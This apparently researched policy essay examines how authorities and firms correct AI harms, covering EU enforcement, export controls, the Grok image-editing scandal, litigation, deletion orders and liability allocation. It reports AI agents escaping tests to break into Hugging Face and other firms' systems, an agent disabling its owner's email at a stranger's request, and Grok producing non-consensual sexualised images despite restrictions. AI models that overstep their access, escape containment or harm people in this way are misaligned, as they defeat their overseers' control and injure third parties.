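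The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The office appeared to expect developers to have their documents ready, and it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. MLex reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests. The evaluation unit has 36 people, which is roughly one for each company, even before counting the work of testing models.

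The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on other companies' models. This last channel could help firms that get no answer from a supplier about a faulty model, because they can now tell an authority with power over that supplier.

In October, the office turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

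The Commission's questions later became more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most useful for correction, because officials can test the answers later.

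On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office had asked questions but had not publicly ordered either company to change anything.

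That pace isn't slow by the Commission's own standards. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened several cases early but imposed no fines in the first year. It opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to go further this time by using all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own statements.

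### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The central question in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from such a test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts among legal experts after Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also got into three companies' systems during a test.

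The best argument for the Commission is in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything a developer does before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it.

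The companies' lawyers can answer that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and that a specific exemption for testing should prevail over a general duty. Under the Act, the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that breaking into a real company counts as such testing. But the phrase seems to have been meant for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside.

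The exemption may apply differently to the two models in the OpenAI case. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it gives less protection to tests of a model that customers can already use.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest power, a recall, may be of little use. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall takes a product off the market, so it wouldn't affect a model that hasn't been released. OpenAI could comply in full and keep running the same tests on its own computers. To prevent another escape, the Commission would need to require mitigation, meaning changes to how the company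 isolates its tests and responds to alarms.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government moved faster, with a law written for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and people. The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the Commerce Department more freedom than an ordinary regulator. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public first, and the statute excludes most of the usual routes for challenging an agency's decision in court. The department doesn't have to show that a product has hurt anyone, because the controls exist to prevent transfers that could harm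 national security or foreign policy.

Export controls are hard to apply to a hosted AI model, because a customer abroad who sends a question to an American data centre receives an answer while the model's weights stay where they are. The US Commerce Department said in guidance from 2009 and 2011 that supplying computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. The case for control is stronger if the department regards the model's answers as controlled technology, or if foreign staff have access to the weights. A supplier that can't quickly separate foreign users from American ones may have to suspend the service for both.

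An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, criticizes the government for creating a licensing system in practice without openly adopting one. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet Anthropic had to take two models out of service, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing a competitor lose its best products for 19 days, a company has good reason to treat such a request as an order.

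The objection concerns correction as well as fairness. Under a published standard, a developer can find out what is wrong with its model, repair it and show that the repair works. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders would struggle to judge whether the models that returned on 1 July were any safer than the ones withdrawn on 12 June.

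A government can justify moving this quickly if a model poses an immediate danger and the supplier won't act. The withdrawal also shows that the company running a hosted model can take it out of service quickly when ordered to.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the network with Grok. People used the button and public requests to Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

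xAI had owned X since March 2025, so one group controlled the model, its filters, Grok's account and the button. The authorities were more scattered.

| Date in January 2026 | What authorities did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its response | |
| 8 | The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | Limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers |
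| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
| 16 | California demanded that xAI stop producing illegal images | |
| 26 | The Commission opened formal proceedings against X | |

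The first change, charging for the feature, was a weak correction. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature in public and made them easier to identify, but paying customers could still make the images and free users could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

The change on 14 January also applied to paying subscribers, and X promised to stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. That limit depends on X knowing a user's location, which people can disguise, and the images remain available wherever the law permits them.

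Reporters soon found ways around the restrictions. *The Guardian* used the separate app to undress real women in short videos, then posted the videos on X. Nine Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok, often warning that the person pictured had not consented. The chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, in mid-January, and for 29 of 43 in the second, at the end of the month.

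Those are rates of 82% and 67%, but the rounds were too small and the prompts too varied to establish that Grok had improved. The results still show that the new restrictions on Grok's public account hadn't removed the behaviour from the chatbot. Reuters gave similar prompts to rival chatbots, which refused.

Ofcom was investigating X as a social network under the Online Safety Act. In February it said it could not investigate images made by the separate Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. It therefore had power over the public account, where X had already made the larger change, but not the app, where more was still getting through.

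Indonesia and Malaysia acted through internet providers rather than the developer or operator. Internet providers can block a service for a whole country within hours. A block also stops harmless uses, and people can get round it with software that hides their location. But a government can offer to lift the block in return for safeguards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X told them about its new safeguards.

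It's impossible to say which authority caused the change of 14 January, because X was facing pressure from several governments and a great deal of bad publicity at once. The formal inquiries can't have caused the earlier change, which X made before Ofcom or the Commission had opened one. By 17 February, Ofcom, the Commission, the British and Irish data protection regulators, prosecutors in Paris and California's attorney general were all investigating. They could still punish what had happened in December and January, and check whether X's fixes worked.

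The EU's ban on AI systems that produce such images, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, would make a similar case simpler. It applies to the AI system whether or not the images appear on a social network, so it also covers a separate app. The test for a developer is whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design. A regulator could examine this much as Reuters did, by submitting the same prompts repeatedly and counting the results.

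Enforcement may also become more centralized. Christoph described a draft of the Digital Omnibus that would give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and of those integrated into very large platforms. Grok falls into both categories.

### What a court can add

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result.

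A lawsuit can produce evidence that a company has chosen not to publish. OpenAI, for example, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from METR and Redwood's investigation. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Those witnesses could include the staff who let a test continue on 27 June, if the judge agrees that their testimony is relevant. A company can still withhold privileged legal advice, as Workday did with its bias tests, and much of the evidence may stay confidential.

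A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and may face repeated penalties, so an injunction has more lasting force than a single fine. Judges can require regular reports or appoint an outside monitor.

A final judgment could take years, but a judge can grant a preliminary injunction while the case continues. The court normally weighs how likely the claimant is to win and how much harm each side would suffer. California's public authorities have some advantage under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of the state's supreme court. If an authority will probably prove that the defendant broke a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable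 harm.

An injunction has to be worded specifically. A judge can't enforce an order to "make AI agents safe", because nobody could say whether OpenAI had obeyed. A useful order would name the enforcement point and the test for compliance. For example, it could require OpenAI to cut off network access during hacking tests, keep the credentials for its monitors out of the agents' reach, or pause a run when staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it already follows the last rule, but a court order would make it harder to drop when a delay becomes expensive.

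Judges know less about these systems than the engineers, and they see only the case in front of them. A rule that fits the tests of July 2026 may be pointless a year later, when the company runs its agents differently. Either side can ask the court to revise an injunction, but that takes time as well.

### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes required companies to destroy a model, usually because they obtained the training data unlawfully. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the model trained on it and most of the benefit.

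The clearest early example is Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about its use of face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used millions of faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. In May 2021, the FTC finalised a settlement that gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the photos.

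The order had limited practical effect. Everalbum had closed the app in August 2020 and renamed itself Paravision. Paravision said its latest model, released that September, used no data from the app's users. The order didn't make the company give up that model, but it prevented a return to the old ones and showed other firms that they could lose a product built on misused data.

Operators can face such orders too. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters until 2020, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers, more often in areas where most residents were Black or Asian. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same. The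 FTC was right to extend the order to suppliers, who may keep a model after their customer has stopped using it. But Rite Aid could only tell suppliers to delete their copies, and couldn't check their computers itself.

Deletion works best when only one company holds the model and the model depends heavily on the disputed data. It is harder once the company has published the weights or used the model to train another. Outsiders also have trouble confirming that no copy remains, so the authority relies largely on the company's sworn statement. Because the usual legal ground is misuse of data, deletion may not be available for a model trained on lawfully obtained text, even if it gives dangerous advice such as mixing bleach with acid.

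### How long it took

The table counts from the first known harm. Where authorities haven't ordered a change, it gives the nearest formal step instead.

| Case | From harm to official action | From action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models, export controls | No starting date, because the controls are preventive | Same day; reversed after 19 days |
| Grok's image editing | 4 days to India's demand; 12 days to Indonesia's block | 12 days from the demand, and 4 from the block, to the main restriction |
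| Attack on Hugging Face, EU | About three months to questions about the incident | No order by 6 December; OpenAI changed its alarm rules itself |
| Attack on Hugging Face, California | 128 days to the lawsuit | Depends on the court |
| Everalbum | About 44 months from the first disputed model to the final order | Up to 90 days for deletion; the app had already closed |
| Rite Aid | More than ten years from the system's introduction to the settlement | The system had been off for over three years |

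These cases are too few and too different to show which kind of authority is fastest. Publicity pushed X to act, and the two FTC cases ended in negotiated settlements. But in every case where a system changed quickly, one company or group controlled both the model and the service, so the authorities didn't have to work out whether an integrator, a host or a developer should make the repair. In the drain case they would have to, and that could take longer than the repair.

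In several cases, the company made its main change before the authority finished, as Waymo did when it updated its cars before filing the recall. Even then, the authority can still test the repair, which the company has less reason to do. For Grok, that would have meant trying the app as well as the public account.

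## Matching responsibility to control

When people have to answer for a system they can't change, Jarmak sees two coherent remedies. Their organisation can give them the authority, access, tools and time to change it, or it can move the responsibility to whoever already has those things. Jarmak is writing about engineering teams and admits that the research behind the advice is limited, but separate firms face the same choice. In the drain case, the retailer could gain some control over the assistant's answers, or the software firm could take over responsibility for keeping them safe.

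### What each remedy takes

| | Giving the retailer control | Moving responsibility to the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Repair deadlines, and notice before the model changes | A promise about the safety of answers, without a cap that makes it worthless |
| Access | Its customers' conversations, and a setting that blocks a topic | The retailer's complaints and product list |
| Staffing | Somebody trained and on duty whenever the assistant is online | Engineers on call for all the firm's customers |
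| Stop authority | The duty manager can switch the assistant off without asking | The firm can switch off a customer's assistant without asking the customer |

The cost of staffing may settle the choice. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes between four and five people working 38 hours each, not counting holidays. Five people at €45,000 each would cost the retailer €225,000 a year, to watch an assistant it rents for €3,600. A software firm with 300 such customers could provide the same team for €750 per customer. Alternatively, the assistant could go offline when the shop closes, and the retailer would lose only some sales.

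Extra access can also do harm, so Jarmak would grant only what the role needs. If the software firm let the retailer rewrite the system prompt, a manager could stop dangerous advice but also delete a safety instruction by accident. A button that blocks one topic is nearly as useful and carries less risk.

A small shop usually can't negotiate such terms, but a regulator can give it more bargaining power. Reed and colleagues describe how the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, does this for outsourced computing. A firm must ensure that its supplier discloses anything likely to materially affect the service and cooperates with the FCA. The supplier must also give the firm, its auditors and the FCA access to the relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist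 similar promises about agents, whose actions are hard to predict. They suggest that regulators could at least publish guidance on what information customers should obtain, which would make it harder for suppliers to refuse to provide it.

The UK can also move some responsibility to suppliers by law. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various emergencies and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model suppliers to become candidates once financial firms depend on their models. But the regime mainly addresses disruption, so a supplier whose model was always available but regularly gave bad advice might do quite well under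 it.

### Operators or developers

In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank wary of regulating algorithms too early, argues that operators should answer for an algorithm's decisions because they choose how to use it. The Niskanen Center, another think tank, summarises this position as holding responsible those who deploy the algorithm, not the engineers who developed it. ITIF (2018), a think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, adds that operators should have controls to check that a system works as intended.

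There are good reasons to hold operators responsible. The same language model can suggest recipes or assess benefit claims, and a developer can't judge the dangers of a use it doesn't know about. The operator decides whether to use a system, profits from it and deals with the people it may hurt. Many laws on negligence and discrimination already apply to operators, so legislators may not need to write new ones. And if operators have to pay for the harm bad systems cause, they will probably stop buying them, which would put pressure on developers without anyone having to trace a fault up the supply chain.

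That pressure depends on customers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one before they buy, and a household-goods shop generally can't. Doctors may have the same problem. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith expect that courts in England and Wales would hold clinicians solely negligent when a software defect harms a patient. A doctor can disregard a program's recommendation but can't repair the program. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects to making lay users deal with malfunctions in safety-critical work, because developers can foresee some that users can't. New and Castro also provide a flowchart for penalising operators, but the Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* points out that it covers what happens after a consumer is injured, and that prevention deserves attention too.

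Others want developers to pay, because only they can change the model. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning injured people wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show what the developer should have done differently, and outsiders rarely know enough about a model to do that. Strict liability leaves the developer, which has the knowledge, to work out how to prevent harm, and gives it a reason to invent new precautions. A successful repair to a hosted model can also protect everyone who uses it.

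Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a milder version that still depends on fault. They would hold a developer to the standard of a prudent expert in its field and examine, for example, whether its safeguards were robust or brittle. Following industry practice might not be enough. They quote the American judge Learned Hand, who held in 1932 that tugboat owners should have had working radios even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

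The trouble with strict liability is that it can charge the developer for other people's decisions. If the AI company always pays, the software firm has little reason to drop its instruction to recommend two products in every answer. The AI company might respond by making its model refuse all questions about cleaning, including sensible ones, or by charging every customer for risks that a few of them create. A developer of open-weight models could face claims over copies it has no power to recall. (Weil is mainly concerned with disasters that begin in the model itself, where this objection is weaker.)

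### Sharing by contribution, knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The regulated firm that uses the AI would still be primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts, but regulators would also consider its suppliers' part in the risk.

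Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, offer a theory for working out each party's part in a harm. Like Leveson, they draw on the study of system safety. A harmful output that nobody foresaw or can explain is hard to trace to somebody's carelessness, so they treat the hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system allows people to do, where people use it and how the organisations around it work. They then consider which parties could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what care each could have taken.

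Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, gives the example of companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Nobody chose the chatbots' words in advance, but companies offered personas such as a "possessive girlfriend", let children use the products and in some cases marketed them to people with mental illness. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple chat programs.

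In the drain case, the conditions could include a catalogue with both bleach and acid in it, an instruction to recommend two products, a missing filter, a weakness in the model's answers about chemicals, and a complaints inbox that nobody reads at weekends. The retailer could have foreseen the danger of the unread inbox, and the software firm could have foreseen the danger of the instruction and the missing filter. If the AI company had seen the weakness in testing, it could have warned its customers. Nobody has to explain why the model wrote that particular sentence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* takes a similar view of AI agents under American negligence law, arguing that responsibility is misallocated if developers are excused because the exact chain of events was new.

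But these criteria can point to different firms. The software firm may have contributed most, the AI company may have known most, and the retailer may have been able to stop the assistant soonest. Reed and colleagues don't say how to weigh the criteria against each other.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty, in which an experimental agent disabled its owner's email at someone else's request. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the agent software who gave it unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that supplied the model. In a case like this, correcting the problem is easier than assigning blame. The owner could restrict that one agent in minutes, and the software's makers could ship safer settings for everybody,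 whatever share of the blame a court later assigned to each.

### One named person

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a financial firm must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine that manager, provided it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

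The attraction of assigning responsibility in advance is that somebody knows the problem is theirs. Firms can be vague about this when left to themselves. Reed and colleagues note that when Ofcom reviewed online platforms' first risk assessments, many didn't clearly identify who was responsible for the process.

The regime can hold a manager responsible when a supplier fails. In April 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by another company in its parent group, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the supplier properly. Abarca didn't run the supplier, but he could have insisted on better evidence that it was ready.

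AI puts senior managers at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, answering for a model that nobody at the firm can change. Reed and colleagues report that the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, recognised that responsible individuals might be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". The reasonable-steps test gives managers some protection, since it doesn't require the impossible. But the model may still be faulty after a manager has taken every reasonable step. The regime works best for decisions the firm can make itself, such as switching a system off or refusing to buy it. To get the model repaired, the manager needs someone at the supplier with a matching duty.

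### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way of assigning liability that doesn't depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. This suggests placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In a 1972 paper, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts look for the party best placed to compare these costs and act on the result, so that courts wouldn't have to make the comparison themselves.

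The test gives an awkward answer when the operator can prevent harm most cheaply today but only the developer can remove the cause. Suppose 500 shops have assistants built on one faulty model, and the bad advice causes injuries costing €1,000 a month per shop. Each shop can immediately block questions about cleaning products, which costs it €200 a month in lost sales and extra phone calls. The developer can correct the model in two months for €300,000. Assume both measures work completely.

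| Who acts | Cost of injuries | Cost of prevention | Total over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €6,000,000 | €0 | €6,000,000 |
| The AI company corrects the model; the shops do nothing | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €1,300,000 |
| The shops block the topic all year | €0 | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| The shops block the topic until the AI company corrects the model | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |

When each shop is considered separately, the shop is the cheapest cost avoider, since €200 a month is far less than €300,000. If only the shops are liable, they will all block the topic indefinitely, because none of them would pay for the repair alone and they may not know who else has the fault. If only the AI company is liable, it will correct the model, but the shops will have no financial reason to block the topic in the meantime, and the injuries will cost €1 million. To get the cheapest result,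 the law would have to make the shops liable for the first two months and the AI company liable after that.

The answer also depends on how many products share the fault. With fewer than 150 shops, continuing to block the topic would cost less over the year than correcting the model. A developer therefore can't judge from one customer's complaint whether a repair is worthwhile. In practice, firms would have to guess most of these figures, and many people would refuse to treat a serious injury as just another cost.

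### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Dividing responsibility among individuals may sometimes be impossible in principle. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem to this effect about groups of people and AI agents. (Cobbe and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, the limit of a firm's view along its supply chain.) The theorem has four axioms for dividing responsibility for a type of outcome:

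- Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly one.

The theorem covers groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. For example, a diagnostic program may feed a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose corrections go back to the diagnostic program. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each agent an autonomy score from 0 to 1. They multiply how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

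Let *A* be the lowest autonomy score in the loop and *n* the number of people and agents in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can give its joint outcome a probability above 1 − *A*. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share can be larger than that, so the shares can't total more than *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

*A* > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In a hypothetical trading system with *A* at 0.621, the shares could total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough for a full allocation. If *A* rises to 0.7, they can total at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Greater transparency helps only if it lowers the agents' autonomy scores. The impossibility doesn't arise without a loop, for example when officials review an AI system's drafts and their decisions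 don't feed back into the system.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this shows the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real organisations.

A critic can reject several of the assumptions, most easily the foreseeability axiom. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting somebody, and does. The axiom would limit the driver's responsibility to 1%, which no court would accept. Courts generally consider whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, and a harm can be foreseeable without being likely.

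The step from autonomy to prediction is doubtful too. If *A* is 1, the formula implies that nobody in the loop can give the outcome any probability. But if a group of agents makes the same mistake nine days out of ten, their manager can confidently predict another without understanding how they work. A proof in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main formula leaves it out.

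Completeness is also open to challenge. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm, so their liabilities don't have to add up to one. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite the rule as a precedent for distributed accountability. Their theorem also depends on outcomes that, by definition, only members of the loop can affect. Such outcomes may be rare in practice, because a retailer with an off switch can affect nearly everything its agents do.

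Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an organisation above the threshold must reduce its agents' autonomy, drop the limits based on causation and foresight, or give up on dividing responsibility fully among individuals. For correction, dropping the foresight limit seems to give up the least. A firm can have a duty to stop a system because it can shut the system down, whether or not it could have predicted what the system would do.

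### Why somebody has to go first

Shared responsibility can leave a fault in place even when everyone agrees on the shares. Suppose three firms must split €30,000 in compensation equally unless a fault is fixed, and any of them could fix it for €12,000. The repair is worthwhile for the three together, but a firm that acts alone spends €12,000 to save itself €10,000, so each waits for the others. Each may also assume that another firm has already dealt with complaints about the fault.

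The law or a contract can instead make one firm the default duty-holder. That firm must stop the fault and pay the injured person in full, but it has a right of recourse to recover the others' shares afterwards. If it repairs the fault, it spends €12,000 and recovers €8,000, for a net cost of €4,000. If it waits, it pays €30,000 and recovers €20,000, for a net cost of €10,000. The right of recourse must cover repairs as well as compensation, because otherwise the firm would still be €2,000 better off waiting.

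The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses a similar order for compensation. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first, then claims against whoever was responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

A default duty-holder should be easy to find, able to stop the system and able to pay. The operator is usually easy to find and can usually stop using the system. Those are better reasons for choosing it than an assumption that it is to blame. A small shop may need insurance to be able to pay. It also needs a contract that preserves its right of recourse, since a liability cap of one year's fees would leave little to recover. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a government-backed group of English lawyers expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI.

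### A model allocation for the retailer's assistant

Struckman (2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in AI supply chains (recourse, repair, reparation and redress) and considers how a party's position and power in the chain may shape the response. The allocation below separates detecting, halting, repairing and compensating, and makes the retailer responsible by default. The deadlines are proposals for the firms to test in a drill. They start when the fault is first reported, except the deadline for preventing a repeat of an unknown fault, which starts when its cause is discovered.

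| Fault | Who detects it | Who halts it, and by when | Who repairs it, and by when | Who compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date returns policy | Retailer, with weekly test questions | Retailer blocks the topic within an hour | Retailer replaces the document the same day | Retailer |
| Dangerous advice caused by the software firm's instructions | Retailer, from complaints; software firm, from automated checks | Retailer blocks the topic or takes the assistant down within 30 minutes | Software firm corrects and tests the instructions within one working day | Retailer first; software firm reimburses it |
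| Dangerous advice caused by the model | Retailer and software firm, as above; AI company, from other customers' reports | Retailer, within 30 minutes | Software firm adds a filter within one working day; AI company corrects the model within 60 days | Retailer first; software firm and AI company reimburse their shares |
| A new model version gives worse answers | Software firm, by asking both versions the same questions | Software firm returns to the old version within four hours | AI company, within 60 days, keeping the old version available until then | Retailer first; software firm or AI company reimburses it, depending on who failed to test or give notice |
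| The assistant reveals another customer's order | Software firm, from access logs; retailer, from complaints | Either firm cuts access to the order database within 15 minutes | Software firm, within two working days and before restoring access | Retailer first; software firm reimburses it |
| The assistant pays refunds it shouldn't | Retailer, from an alert when refunds reach a daily limit | Payment system refuses refunds above the limit at once; retailer cancels the assistant's credentials within 15 minutes | Software firm, within two working days | Retailer bears the loss; software firm reimburses it if the connection was faulty |
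| Harmful answers with no known cause | Whoever receives the first report, who tells the other firms the same day | Retailer, within 30 minutes | Software firm finds the cause within five working days; whoever controls it prevents a repeat within ten more | Retailer first; the firms settle their shares later |

The retailer stops most of these faults because it can stop them without understanding them. If it has nobody on duty at night, the software firm needs the authority to stop the assistant, or the assistant should be offline then. The software firm leads the search for an unknown cause because it is the only one of the three that deals directly with both others.

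Some faults call for a design that reduces the need to detect them. Jarmak runs a data service in which every request carries the permissions of the person making it, so an agent can't gain more access than that person has. If the retailer's assistant looked up orders with the customer's own login, it would be much less likely to show one customer another's address. But some legitimate requests would fail for lack of permission, and staff would have to handle them.

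The AI company's 60-day deadlines are the least realistic entries, because a small software firm is unlikely to get a large developer to accept them. If the developer refuses, the software firm should take on the duty itself, keep its filter in place and have a replacement model tested and ready, because it can't retrain the faulty one.
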